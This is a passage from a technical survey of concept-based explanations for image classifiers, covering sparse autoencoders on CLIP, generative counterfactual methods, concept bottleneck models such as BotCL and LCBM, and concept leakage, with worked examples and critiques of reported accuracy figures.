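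A strict limit on the number of concepts per decision also makes the accuracy more meaningful. Antonio De Santis and colleagues replaced the names of the bird concepts with random phrases like "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 mark the images again. The resulting classifier did about as well as the real one when each decision used ten or more concepts. The real concepts were clearly better only at three to five. With enough concepts, a classifier can evidently get the information it needs from their combined scores, whatever the names mean.

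This is a serious problem for *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026), which reports the smallest loss of all. Its method uses an SAE on CLIP to find candidate concepts, and language models to describe them and score their relevance. It then selects a set that can rebuild CLIP's image vectors and writes each vector as a weighted sum of the concepts' text vectors. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 87.0%. But the search for the number of concepts per image starts at 650, and this CLIP model's image vectors have only 768 dimensions. With that many independent directions, almost any set of phrases could rebuild most of the vector. The three concepts shown to the user may be accurate, but they are a small part of the calculation.

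The scoring step causes another problem, because the language model is told to reject shortcuts such as background features. This makes the explanations sound more sensible, but if CLIP recognises planes by the sky, they are less likely to reveal it.

Most of this work explains large pretrained encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, not small classifiers trained for one task. The ResNets in the table are the exception, but the interpretable model there is a new classifier built on the original's activations, so explanations of its predictions may not apply to the original. None of the methods in the table was tested on a digit classifier. For a classifier with only a few classes and a few dozen activations, NMF may well be enough.

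### Concepts at several scales

An SAE trained on whole-image vectors can find "street" but can't show where the street is. Training on patches instead allows an SAE to find a wheel, though it may miss the scene. Two methods from 2026 are designed to connect whole-image and patch-level concepts.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, train a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK on CLIP's patches, after averaging the activations of patches that look alike. They then search for parent and child concepts. "Turtle" becomes the parent of "turtle shell" if it is active in nearly all the patches where "turtle shell" is active, with patches weighted by how strongly "turtle shell" is active. Using patches avoids treating "field" as the parent of "cow" just because cows are often photographed in fields. Absorption could still make the search miss a parent, since a "turtle" entry that stays at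 zero on shells would not qualify. The readable classifier reached 78.9% on ImageNet.

Benou and Riklin Raviv train separate dictionaries for patches and whole images, with 8,192 and 2,048 entries, and learn a sparse matrix C that connects them:

approximate image-level strengths = ReLU(C × pooled patch-level strengths + b)

All the numbers in C are zero or positive, so each image-level concept is a sum of parts. When compared with the annotated parts of 11 broad categories in PartImageNet, such as the wings and tail of a bird, the learned connections scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that accounts for both incorrect and missing links. Counting which concepts occur together scored 0.71. The annotations were also used to choose which entry stood for each category and part, so the test shows that the links are good once the right entries have been identified.

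The class prediction uses only the image-level strengths, which C approximates from the patches. A part listed in an explanation therefore helps predict the image-level concept, but CLIP may have computed that concept from something else. Benou and Riklin Raviv set the "snake body" concept to zero inside the snake's outline, which lowered the predicted class's probability by 16.7% on average. However, the change reached the prediction through C, so the experiment tests their readable classifier rather than CLIP itself.

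## Generative models that change one part of an image at a time

A person has to work out what a cluster or dictionary entry means by looking at the patches that show it most strongly and guessing what they share. A generative model makes this more direct because it can draw the same 7 with and without its top stroke. The effect of the edit is the difference between the probabilities the classifier assigns to the two drawings.

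### Redrawing a digit from a few numbers

Most of this work on digits uses a VAE, in which an encoder computes the latent factors and a decoder redraws the image from them. Training minimises

loss = (difference between the image and its redrawing) + KL(encoded factors ‖ standard bell curves)

The first term makes the redrawings accurate. The second keeps the factors close to a fixed distribution, so random factors also decode into plausible digits. Changing one factor might thicken the strokes, and another might slant them.

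This loss does not involve the classifier, so the factors describe only the dataset. Thickness gets a factor because it varies between writers, even if it hardly matters for telling a 3 from an 8. The shape of the loops does matter, but it may be spread over several factors, and no unsupervised method can be guaranteed to separate the underlying factors of variation without further assumptions. The methods below therefore use the classifier during training.

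### Training some factors to move the output

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues divide the factors into K causal factors, α, and L other factors, β. They train the decoder to maximise

C(α, Y) + λ · D

Here Y is the class the classifier assigns, C measures how strongly α influences Y, D measures how well the generated images match the dataset, and λ sets the balance between C and D. The model needs β because a realistic digit also has a slant and a thickness.

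C is the mutual information between α and Y:

C = H(Y) − average of H(Y | α), where H = −Σ p log₂ p

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose α is a single switch that is on in half of the generated images and raises the probability of an 8 from 0.05 to 0.95. Over all the images, a 3 and an 8 are equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the switch's position reduces the uncertainty to −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits, so the switch carries 0.71 bits of information about Y.

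Besides how often the prediction changes, C depends on how often the switch is on and how far it moves the probability. If the same switch were on in only 10% of the images, it would carry 0.30 bits. A switch that was on half the time and moved the probability from 0.4 to 0.6 would change every prediction but carry only 0.03 bits.

C can also miss an effect completely because it averages over β. For example, a switch might turn upright digits into 8s and slanted digits into 3s when it is on, and do the opposite when it is off. If half the digits are upright, the average probability of an 8 is 0.5 in both positions and C is zero, although flipping the switch changes every prediction. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues describe a variant that holds β fixed and would detect this switch. Missing it may not matter much, since a concept that reverses its meaning from one image to the next is hard to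 understand.

### Why the influence counts as causal

Mutual information normally measures association, which can exist without a causal effect. If people who press hard on the pen also tended to close the loops of their 3s, thick strokes in real digits would be associated with the answer "8" even if thickness had no effect on the classifier's output.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore start from a causal measure called information flow. It compares the outputs that follow when someone sets α to different values, written do(α):

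information flow = average over α of KL(p(Y | do(α)) ‖ average of p(Y | do(α′)) over all values α′)

In their model, α and β are independent, both determine the image, and only the image determines the output. Since nothing else influences α, picking out the images where α happens to be 2 gives the same distribution as setting α to 2. So p(Y | do(α)) = p(Y | α), and information flow equals mutual information. They acknowledge that this equality depends on how they built the model.

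On MNIST, they estimate C at each training step by drawing 100 values of α and combining each with 25 values of β. They decode the resulting 2,500 sets of factors, run the classifier on the images and average its probabilities for each α.

They also work out what the objective finds in simple cases. If the data spread equally in all directions and the classifier has a flat boundary, the best causal factor is perpendicular to the boundary and the other factors are parallel to it. A classifier that requires two conditions at once is harder to explain. With a small λ, both causal factors point in the one direction that changes the output fastest, so the user sees the same concept twice. A larger λ makes them point in different directions, because two parallel factors can't reproduce the variety in the data.

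The user has to choose K, L and λ, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest a search:

1. Start with no causal factors and add other factors until D stops improving.
2. Turn one of these factors into a causal factor, then raise λ until D is close to its earlier level.
3. Repeat step 2 until C levels off, and keep the settings from just before that point.

### A 3 against an 8, and three kinds of clothes

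For a classifier that separates 3s from 8s with 99.6% accuracy, the search found one causal factor and seven others. Changing the causal factor turned one digit into the other without changing its slant or thickness. Changing the others altered the digit's style but not the classifier's output. With the digits 1, 4 and 9, changing one causal factor in small steps closed the left branch of a 4 into the loop of a 9, while the stem did not move.

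The evidence for these digit results is mostly pictures, and the difference between a 3 and an 8 is easy to see in advance. The Fashion-MNIST experiment includes measurements. The classifier sorted T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy, and the search found two causal factors and four others. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replaced one factor at a time with a random value, redrew the test images and ran the classifier again. Accuracy dropped significantly when they replaced a causal factor and hardly changed for any of the others.

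This shows that the training's effect held for images not used in training. It is weaker evidence that the factors are good explanations, because the training had selected the causal factors for their influence, and nobody tested whether people could say what the factors represented.

C also puts an upper limit on how much of the classifier's answer the causal factors leave unexplained. In the clothes experiment, C reached 1.49 bits out of a maximum of log₂ 3 = 1.58 for three classes, so at most 0.10 bits of uncertainty remain. The error rate when guessing the classifier's answer from α is at most half that number, so at least 95% of the answers on generated images can be guessed correctly from α. A VAE with 8 filters per layer instead of 64 was too small to achieve both a high C and realistic clothes.

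### Switches for strokes

A factor that varies continuously is an awkward way to represent a top stroke, which a digit either has or lacks. Tran and colleagues give each concept an on/off switch s and a variant v, and pass their product to the decoder:

code for the concept = s × v

For a bottom stroke, the switch s determines whether the letter has one, and v determines its length. Tran and colleagues set v to |x| + 0.5, where x follows a bell curve, so v is never below 0.5. If v itself followed an ordinary bell curve, it would often be close to zero, and the decoder would receive almost the same code whether the switch was on or off. Separate factors control properties of the whole letter, such as its slant and width.

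The three switches found for a classifier of the letters A to F correspond to a bottom, a middle and a right stroke. Flipping one switch at a time turned an E into an F (bottom), a C (middle) or a B (right). Filling in the other letters in the same way gives the following table.

| Letter | Bottom stroke | Middle stroke | Right stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
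| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes |
| E | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | No | Yes | No |

The table also shows why the switches shouldn't be independent. Four of the six letters have a bottom stroke, four have a middle stroke, and every letter has at least one of the two. If the letters are equally common, independent switches would leave out both strokes in one image out of nine, and the classifier's answers to these meaningless shapes would count towards C.

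Tran and colleagues instead estimate how often each combination of switches occurs by running the encoder on the dataset and averaging the results. They trained the model on MNIST ten times with each approach. With independent switches, some runs had a high estimated influence even though flipping the switches on test images changed few predictions. Estimating the combinations gave a more reliable measure of influence.

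### Why influence alone doesn't produce strokes

For the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, the method found a top stroke and a middle stroke. In the ideal case, a 1 has neither, a 7 has the top stroke, a 4 has the middle stroke and a 9 has both. If the digits are also equally common, knowing which strokes are present gives 2 bits of information about the class, the most that any explanation can give for four classes.

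But any other code that gives each digit its own combination of switches also carries 2 bits. For example, one switch could turn a 1 into a 9 and a 4 into a 7. The influence term gives no reason to prefer strokes over this, so Tran and colleagues add two penalties:

size penalty = average of |x̂ − x̂′| over all pixels and switches

direction penalty = the part of that change that removes ink when a switch goes on, or adds ink when it goes off

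Here x̂ is the redrawn image and x̂′ is the same image with one switch flipped. The direction penalty also makes "on" always mean that something is present. On MNIST, the weight of the size penalty rises from 5 to 100 during training, presumably so that the switches learn to change the image before the penalty strongly limits the size of those changes.

Without the penalties, training produced a switch that turns a 4, a 7 or a 9 into a 1. An ideal version of this switch carries 0.81 bits on its own, compared with 1 bit for the top stroke. It isn't the best choice even by the influence measure, so training can evidently end in a poor solution. The penalties help prevent this one because replacing a whole digit changes many pixels.

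Tran and colleagues also ran the method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues on the letters. The causal factor with the largest effect turned one D into a B and another D into a C. This is a weakness because a user couldn't tell which stroke the factor stands for. However, the older method had neither switches nor penalties, so the comparison doesn't show how much each helps.

Tran and colleagues measured the gain in consistency from the penalties only on the best four of ten training runs, so a user who trains the model once may not get that gain. The approach is also better suited to concepts that are either present or absent than to ones like the colour of a bird's wing, which has no natural "off" position because a wing always has some colour.

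### Counting the predictions that change

To score a set of switches, Tran and colleagues define the total transition effect (TTE):

TTE = (1/M) Σᵢ Σᵤ,ᵥ [wᵢ(u→v, on) + wᵢ(u→v, off)]

M is the number of switches, and wᵢ(u→v, on) is the share of images in class u that the classifier assigns to class v after switch i is turned on. The score in this form is constant, because every image is assigned to some class and the shares for each starting class therefore add up to 1. With four digits, the total is always 8, made up of 4 for "on" and 4 for "off". The published values vary between runs, so the calculation must have left out unchanged predictions, where u and v are the same.

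With that correction, the ideal top-stroke switch scores 4, because turning it on changes a 1 into a 7 and a 4 into a 9, and turning it off reverses both changes. But the switch that replaces digits with a 1 also scores 4. Turning it off changes three digits into a 1, and turning it on changes a 1 into one of the others. The TTE is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the switches do, but it gives a useful concept and a useless one the same score.

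### One set of concepts for several classifiers

An organisation may run several classifiers on the same images, and a separate set of concepts for each would take a long time to read. SurroCBM, by Pan and colleagues, learns one set of latent factors for all of them. It then trains a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the classifiers' outputs from these factors alone. A mask selects the factors for each classifier, and a small decision tree uses them to predict that classifier's output. Each node of the tree chooses a branch using a weighted sum of the factors.

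The loss has three parts:

loss = (error in redrawing the image) + λ₁ · (disagreement with the classifiers) + λ₂ · (complexity)

The complexity term covers overlap between the factors, the number of factors selected and the size of the trees. After the first round of training, the model generates more training images by holding constant the factors that matter for a classifier and varying the rest. It then trains on the classifier's outputs for these images.

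On the three-digit images of TripleMNIST, the number of factors selected for each task matched the number of digits that matter.

| Task | Factors selected | Nodes in the tree | Accuracy | Accuracy with generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | 1 | 2 | 93.6% | 96.0% |
| Whole number even | 1 | 2 | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| Last two digits equal | 2 | 8 | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Sum of the digits | 3 | 27 | 51.6% | 73.2% |

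The generated images helped in every task, but the surrogate for the sum is still wrong for more than a quarter of the images, even though the three digits determine the sum exactly. Either the factors don't identify the digits precisely enough or the tree doesn't add them correctly, and in both cases the tree's rules are a poor guide to the classifier. In the simpler tasks, the mask lists what the surrogate needs, but the classifier might reach the same answers in another way.

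Pan and colleagues also list the MNIST digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 among their test data, but they show no results for them.

### From digits to faces and retinas

VAEs tend to generate blurry photographs, so methods for larger images have often used generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. In StyleGAN2, a well-known GAN, thousands of internal values control the generated image, and many of them each change a single visible property, such as hair length.

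*Explaining in Style* (2021) introduced StylEx, which trains a StyleGAN2 for a particular classifier. StylEx adds an encoder so that it can redraw real photographs, and it gives the generator the classifier's output as an extra input. The loss also penalises any difference between the classifier's output for a photograph and its output for the redrawn version.

A search called AttFind then looks for the numbers that affect the classifier's output. To explain the class "cat", it takes images that the classifier doesn't call cats and raises and lowers each number. It keeps the change that raises the cat score most on average, sets aside the images where that change had a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

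The table shows how often changing up to ten of these properties flipped the prediction. The middle column gives the results for a generator trained without the classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary generator | Generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
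| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% |

The ordinary generator was good enough for faces, but it produced only healthy retinas, so no change could produce the signs of disease. People recognised the StylEx properties fairly easily, choosing correctly 92% to 98% of the time in a matching task. When asked to describe the most important property for perceived age, every participant mentioned glasses.

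*Explaining in Style* warns that these edits show what changes the classifier's output, and that those effects may reflect a bias in its training data. For example, adding glasses to a face shifts this classifier's output towards "older", but this doesn't show that glasses are a reliable sign of age.

*Img2Tab* (Song, Shyn and Kim, 2023) uses StyleGAN's numbers to build a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. It encodes each image as a list of these numbers and classifies the list with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The classifier reached 98.2% accuracy on MNIST digits and 97.9% on perceived gender, where ordinary image networks scored 97.0% to 98.1%.

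Users can remove a concept they consider unfair by masking its number and training the classifier again. Song and colleagues did this for smiling and make-up, and concluded that the new classifier contained no information about either. This is doubtful, because in their own results masking any one of the four most important concepts changed accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Other numbers must therefore carry much the same information, and some may well reflect make-up too.

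### What the causal claim covers

When a researcher changes one factor in a generated image and the classifier's output changes, the edit must have caused it, because everything else stayed the same. This is stronger causal evidence than a correlation between a concept and a class, but it applies only to images the generator can produce.

The retina result shows that a negative finding can be misleading. A user with the ordinary generator would have found no property that affected the classifier, because the generator couldn't draw the ones that did. Small details are especially easy to miss. If a digit classifier depends on a shift of half a pixel, a VAE that draws slightly blurred digits may never reveal it.

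A factor may also change more than its name suggests. If a factor called "glasses" also smooths the skin around the eyes, both changes affect the classifier's output, but the user may attribute the whole effect to the glasses. With digits, a reader can compare the two images and see every pixel that changed, but this is much harder with faces. The causal concept effect similarly measures how changing a concept affects the output, but for concepts that someone has labelled in advance.

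Redrawing an image can change the classifier's prediction even when no factor is changed. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues account for this by reporting the classifier's accuracy on images that the VAE has redrawn with all factors unchanged. The TTE doesn't reveal this problem, because Tran and colleagues group the images by the classifier's prediction for the redrawn version. If the VAE turns a faint 7 into a 1, they count it as a 1 from the start.

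Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, offer a way to separate the generator's mistakes from the classifier's behaviour. They train a decoder to redraw images from the activations of one of the classifier's layers, and an ordinary autoencoder of the same design that is unconnected to the classifier. If both redrawings lose the texture of a handbag, the decoder is probably the cause. If only the redrawing from the classifier's activations loses it, the layer has probably discarded the texture. This doesn't test any single concept, but a similar comparison would be useful for most methods in this family.

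### Diffusion models and the state of the field in 2026

Many recent methods use diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture appears. They produce realistic photographs, but early explanation methods were slow because they had to follow the classifier's gradient through these steps for every edit. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) measured several such methods at 50 to 100 seconds per image. The paper's own method, DiDAE, produced 12 edited faces per second, and 64 images per second on a simpler dataset.

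DiDAE is faster because it makes the edit before it starts drawing. For photographs, it encodes the image with CLIP and splits the resulting vector z into directions, for example with SVD. It then changes z along one direction v, and a diffusion model draws the result while keeping details of the original. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum w · z, the following change exactly reverses it:

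z′ = z − 2 · (w · z) / (w · v) · v

For any other classifier, DiDAE first fits a weighted sum that imitates it.

Almost any direction can reverse the score if the change is large enough. For example, w = (2, 0.1) and z = (1, 1) give a score of 2.1. Reversing it to −2.1 takes a step of 2.1 along the first direction or 42 along the second. A reversed prediction therefore doesn't show that a direction strongly affects the classifier's output. The size of the step is more informative, and a step of 42 would probably also produce an image unlike any photograph.

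An edit may also change the classifier's prediction through a faint pattern that no person would notice. Bender and Morik check for this by training a second classifier to imitate the first and counting only edits that change both classifiers' predictions. For a classifier of blond hair, 42% of DiDAE's edits passed, compared with 12% to 27% for three older diffusion methods and 92% for SCE, a much slower method from 2025.

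Separate concepts are still hard to find, even though generated images have improved. In a test with a small square on a plain background, SVD recovered the brightness of the square and of the background, but mixed the square's horizontal and vertical positions. Bender and Morik note that two diagonal directions describe the position just as well. The encoder for this test had also learned from the true brightness and position values, an advantage that a user with unlabelled photographs would lack.

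Other work builds concepts into the diffusion model itself. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) adds a layer of readable concepts that users can turn on and off while the model generates an image. This avoids a separate classifier that works on noisy images, but the edits explain the built-in classifier rather than one already in use. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses a diffusion model to split images into concepts without labels, then searches these concepts for shortcuts that a classifier might rely on.

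Retraining gives some evidence that such edits can reveal real shortcuts. Bender and Morik trained a classifier on pictures of squares in which the background brightness almost always matched the class. They then edited the pictures to change the prediction without changing the square's own brightness, and added the edited pictures to the training data with their original labels. Accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 51% to 92%. When the task was to classify blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 74% to 78%.

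## Classifiers trained to decide through learned concepts

The methods so far are used to explain classifiers that have already been trained. The alternative is to train a classifier that can only reach its answer through concepts. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that are interpretable from the start, because explaining black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Most of the models below learn their concepts without labels.

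### The bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model computes

prediction = g(c(x))

where c turns the image x into a short list of concept scores and g turns those scores into a class. Nothing else about the image reaches g. A user can therefore intervene by correcting a score, for example by setting "top stroke" to 1 for a faint 7, and see how the prediction changes.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) used labelled concepts and compared three ways of training c and g. The two parts can learn independently, with g learning from the true concept labels; in sequence, with g learning from the scores that c produces; or jointly, with a single loss. Models trained in each of these ways were about as accurate as ordinary networks on the paper's tasks.

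Without concept labels, the class labels do little to determine what the concepts should be, because many different codes can separate the classes equally well, as with the stroke switches of Tran and colleagues. Models that learn their own concepts therefore need additional training goals, and they differ mainly in those goals.

### SENN and ProtoPNet

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced the self-explaining neural network, SENN, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). It computes each class score as a weighted sum of concepts:

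score = Σⱼ θⱼ(x) · cⱼ(x)

A network computes the weights θ for each image, but a penalty on gradients keeps the model close to a fixed weighted sum around any given image. An autoencoder learns the concepts by reconstructing the image from them. According to *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), the concepts should preserve the relevant information, overlap little and be immediately understandable. The gradient penalty takes a lot of computation for large images because it requires the derivative of every concept with respect to every pixel.

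The prototypical part network, ProtoPNet, compares parts of an image with parts of training images. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) train it with class labels only. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, and ProtoPNet finds the vector closest to each learned prototype. A prototype contributes more to a weighted sum for each class when the match is closer.

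According to *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, training repeats three steps: adjust the network and the prototypes, replace each prototype with a patch from a training image, and refit the final weights. Because of the replacement, users can see every prototype as a real piece of an image. However, ProtoPNet needs far more concepts than the next model.

### From image to class in BotCL

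Wang and colleagues call their model BotCL, short for bottleneck concept learner. It uses 20 concepts for MNIST and 50 for photographs, and classifies an image as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of activation vectors, F. BotCL adds a code for each position to the grid, giving F′.
2. Slot attention compares a learned vector cⱼ for each concept with every position: aⱼ = φ(Q(cⱼ)ᵀK(F′)). Q and K are small networks, and φ turns the results into values between 0 and 1. High values show where the concept appears.
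3. BotCL adds up these values and computes the concept activation, tⱼ = tanh(Σ aⱼ), a score for the presence of the concept. A total of 0.1 gives a score of 0.10, and a total of 2 gives 0.96.
4. A single linear layer computes the class scores, ŷ = Wt.

The choice of the function φ depends on the type of image. Concepts compete for each position on MNIST, where a piece of ink usually belongs to one stroke, but not in photographs, where a colour and a shape can occupy the same place.

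### What the training rewards

In addition to the classification loss, BotCL uses a loss that acts on all the concept scores together. For digits, this can be the reconstruction loss ‖D(t) − x‖², where a decoder D reconstructs the image x from the scores t alone.

The contrastive loss instead compares pairs of images. It rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1, written t̂ = 2t − 1, and computes the similarity s = σ(t̂ · t̂′), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss is

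−log s for two images of the same class, and −log(1 − s) for two images of different classes

If two images agree on three of four concepts, then t̂ · t̂′ = 2 and s = 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if both images are 7s, but 2.13 if one is a 3 and the other an 8 (ignoring a weight that corrects for same-class pairs being rarer). Penalizing this similarity is a questionable way to find strokes, since a 3 and an 8 share most of theirs. The loss also encourages the same scores for a 7 with a bar through its stem and a 7 without one.

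Three further loss terms apply to individual concepts. The consistency loss encourages each concept to pick out regions with similar activations in different images, and the distinctiveness loss penalises different concepts for picking out similar regions. A quantisation loss pushes every score towards 0 or 1, so that users can read it as "absent" or "present". Large weights on the consistency and distinctiveness losses could cause training to fail, but changing the weights otherwise hardly affected accuracy on CUB-200 and ImageNet, so accuracy is little help in choosing between sets of concepts.

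### Accuracy, and why redrawing only suits digits

Wang and colleagues report these accuracies, with LeNet as the plain network for MNIST and ResNet-18 for the photographs:

| Model | MNIST | CUB-200 | ImageNet, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.8% | 73.1% | 78.6% |
| k-means concepts | 78.1% | 6.3% | 42.7% |
| PCA concepts | 65.3% | 4.4% | 13.9% |
| SENN | 98.5% | 64.2% | 67.3% |
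| ProtoPNet | 98.1% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| BotCL, reconstruction | 98.3% | 69.3% | 72.0% |
| BotCL, contrastive | 98.0% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

The k-means and PCA versions find concepts in a network's activations and then train a linear classifier on them. Their low accuracy shows how much BotCL gains by learning the concepts and the classifier together. BotCL's contrastive version is more accurate than the plain network on photographs, but it is less accurate with more than 200 ImageNet classes, and training fails with 300 or more concepts.

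De Santis and colleagues got a less favourable result for BotCL on CUB-200. With a ResNet-18, contrastive BotCL reached 51.1% and a plain network 68.0%. The gap was smaller with a vision transformer, with BotCL at 75.5% and the plain network at 78.7%. In both papers the researchers' own model was the best concept-based one on photographs, so BotCL's lead over a plain network should carry little weight until an independent group reproduces it.

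The reconstruction version does worse on photographs because the decoder receives only the concept scores, not the concepts' locations. This hardly matters for digits, whose parts appear in predictable places. But a photograph with a yellow head on the left can have the same scores as one with a yellow head on the right. If a pixel is bright (1) in half of such images and dark (0) in the other half, the decoder's best output is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 in every image. A concept for the yellow head can't reduce this error much, but one for the overall brightness of the background can, so the loss favours the wrong concepts.

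Digits cause a similar problem when their position is unpredictable. On the task of adding two digits placed side by side, reconstruction BotCL reached only 18% accuracy in the tests by De Santis and colleagues, compared with 45% for the contrastive version. This is probably partly because a score for "7" doesn't specify which side the decoder should draw the 7 on, although the task is also harder in other ways.

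### Turning a 9 into a 0

Of the five concepts that BotCL uses most often on MNIST, a 0 and a 9 share three and differ in one, which marks the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke. When Wang and colleagues set this concept to zero and reran the decoder, the 9 looked like a 0. Another concept seems to represent a gap where a stroke would complete a circle. Setting it to zero for a 7 added a circle at the top and made the digit look more like a 9.

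The concept for a gap shows that learned concepts needn't be strokes. A person would probably describe a 7 by its strokes, but the absence of a loop distinguishes it from a 9 equally well. The *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* add that only eight of the 20 MNIST concepts were ever active. Eight yes-or-no scores allow 256 combinations, more than enough for ten digits.

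These redrawings show what the decoder learned, but the prediction comes from the separate linear layer. To test whether the concept affects the prediction, we can remove it from that layer's input too. Suppose the 9's lower stroke has a weight of 4 for the class 9 and −3 for the class 0, and a loop shared by both digits has weights of 2 for the 9 and 3 for the 0. With both concepts present, the scores are 6 for a 9 and 0 for a 0. Without the lower stroke, they are 2 and 3, so the prediction also changes, from 9 to 0. With other weights, the drawing could change while the prediction stayed the same.

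Participants found some consistent element in BotCL's MNIST concepts in 82% of responses, compared with 100% for concepts that the researchers had marked by hand and 12% for random scribbles. They agreed less on what the element was. Wang and colleagues also tested BotCL on synthetic shapes, where the relevant concepts are known.

### LCBM and the ten digits

De Santis and colleagues argue that one number per concept is too little for an accurate classifier. Their model, LCBM, gives each concept a score of 0 (absent) or 1 (present) and an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that records details. For the concept "vehicle", these details could include colour and size. LCBM compares the embedding with a learned prototype to get the probability that the concept is present, then draws the score from that probability.

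LCBM is trained to reconstruct the image, predict the class and keep each concept's average activity across images close to a target. With a target of 20%, the model can assign a concept a probability of 1 in a fifth of the images and 0 in the rest. Applying the target to each image separately would instead push the probability of every concept toward 20% in every image.

On the even/odd task, LCBM's ten concepts matched the ten digits, although its only training labels were "even" and "odd". The table gives the match as an F1 score.

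| Model | Even/odd: accuracy | Match | Addition: accuracy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 98.6% | – | 73.5% | – |
| LCBM | 97.3% | 0.88 | 75.4% | 0.81 |
| SENN | 96.1% | 0.61 | 59.6% | 0.58 |
| ProtoPNet | 97.5% | 0.26 | 70.5% | 0.24 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 98.0% | 0.47 | 44.8% | 0.45 |

ProtoPNet's low match isn't necessarily a failure, because its prototypes are parts of images and a corner can belong to several digits. LCBM was helped by the researchers' choice of ten concepts and by its reconstruction loss, which trains it to distinguish a 2 from a 4 even though both are even. The result shows that LCBM can recover the digits from the images, but not that a classifier needs them to tell even from odd.

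An intervention test on the same task was less convincing. When the researchers flipped concept scores at random, accuracy fell only to 50%. If each concept stood for one digit and all had equal weight, flipping all ten for an image of a 4 would switch off the 4 and switch on the other four even digits and all five odd ones. The model should then predict "odd", and accuracy should fall far below 50%. Flipping the scores had a strong effect on most of the other datasets.

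On CUB-200, De Santis and colleagues report 60.5% for LCBM with ResNet-18 and 68.0% for the plain network. With a vision transformer, the difference was only 0.6 points. The ResNet-18 gap contradicts their claim that LCBM is always within one or two points of a plain network.

### Viewing concepts with a generator

*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisCoIN, which combines a concept-based classifier with an image generator. VisCoIN keeps a trained classifier and a trained StyleGAN2 fixed and learns three parts: one that extracts concepts from the classifier's hidden layers, a linear layer that predicts the class from these concepts, and a translator that turns them into input for the generator.

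The training goals include matching the original classifier's output, redrawing the image and using few concepts at a time. A person should find the redrawn image similar to the input, and the original classifier should give both the same prediction. To view a concept, a user multiplies its strength by up to about four and compares the new image with the old. For one bird species, this made a red eye larger.

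VisCoIN can redraw photographs where BotCL can't, partly because its concepts keep some information about location. Each concept is a small grid of values. The translator receives the whole grid, while the linear layer uses a single number per concept. The generator has also already learned to produce images of birds.

The readable classifier reached 79.4% accuracy on CUB-200, compared with 80.6% for the original. On a dataset of car models, it reached 79.9%, compared with 82.3%. Parekh and colleagues then removed the important concepts from test images of birds, redrew the images and classified them again. The predicted class's probability fell by a median of 0.25, compared with 0.03 when they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. This is decent evidence that the important concepts matter to the readable classifier.

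Some concepts still change more than one thing. One that the researchers named "eye squint" also adds a beard.

### Fitting a bottleneck to a trained network

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, also keep a trained network but don't need a generator. They find concept vectors with CRAFT's matrix factorisation and measure the cosine similarity between an image's activations and each vector. A linear classifier predicts the class from these similarities.

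The similarities are almost never exactly zero, so all 3,000 ImageNet concepts would otherwise affect every decision. To prevent this, Schrodi and colleagues subtract a learned offset from each similarity and keep only the highest scores, the TopK rule that some sparse autoencoders use. They also switch off random concepts during training because early versions relied too much on a single concept.

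| Dataset | Original network | Bottleneck with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.3% |
| CUB-200 | 76.7% | 75.0% |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 53.7% | 51.2% |

The ImageNet version uses an average of 42 concepts per image, which is far fewer than 3,000 but still makes for a long explanation. The examples in the paper list the top five concepts and group the rest as "others".

Users can correct the model by changing its weights. Schrodi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest weight changes for three misclassified images, including a flamingo that the model had called a goose. After tuning the size of the changes, they corrected all three errors without lowering test accuracy.

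### How concept scores can leak the class

A concept score can contain more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose that 5s and 7s both have a top stroke, and that a model gives this concept a score t of 0.7 for every 5 and 0.9 for every 7. A user would read both scores as "top stroke present", but the linear layer can tell the two digits apart perfectly by computing 10t − 8, which is −1 for a 5 and 1 for a 7.

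This is information leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as the uncertainty about the class that the exact score removes, beyond what the yes-or-no version already tells us:

leakage = H(class | yes-or-no concept) − H(class | yes-or-no concept and exact score)

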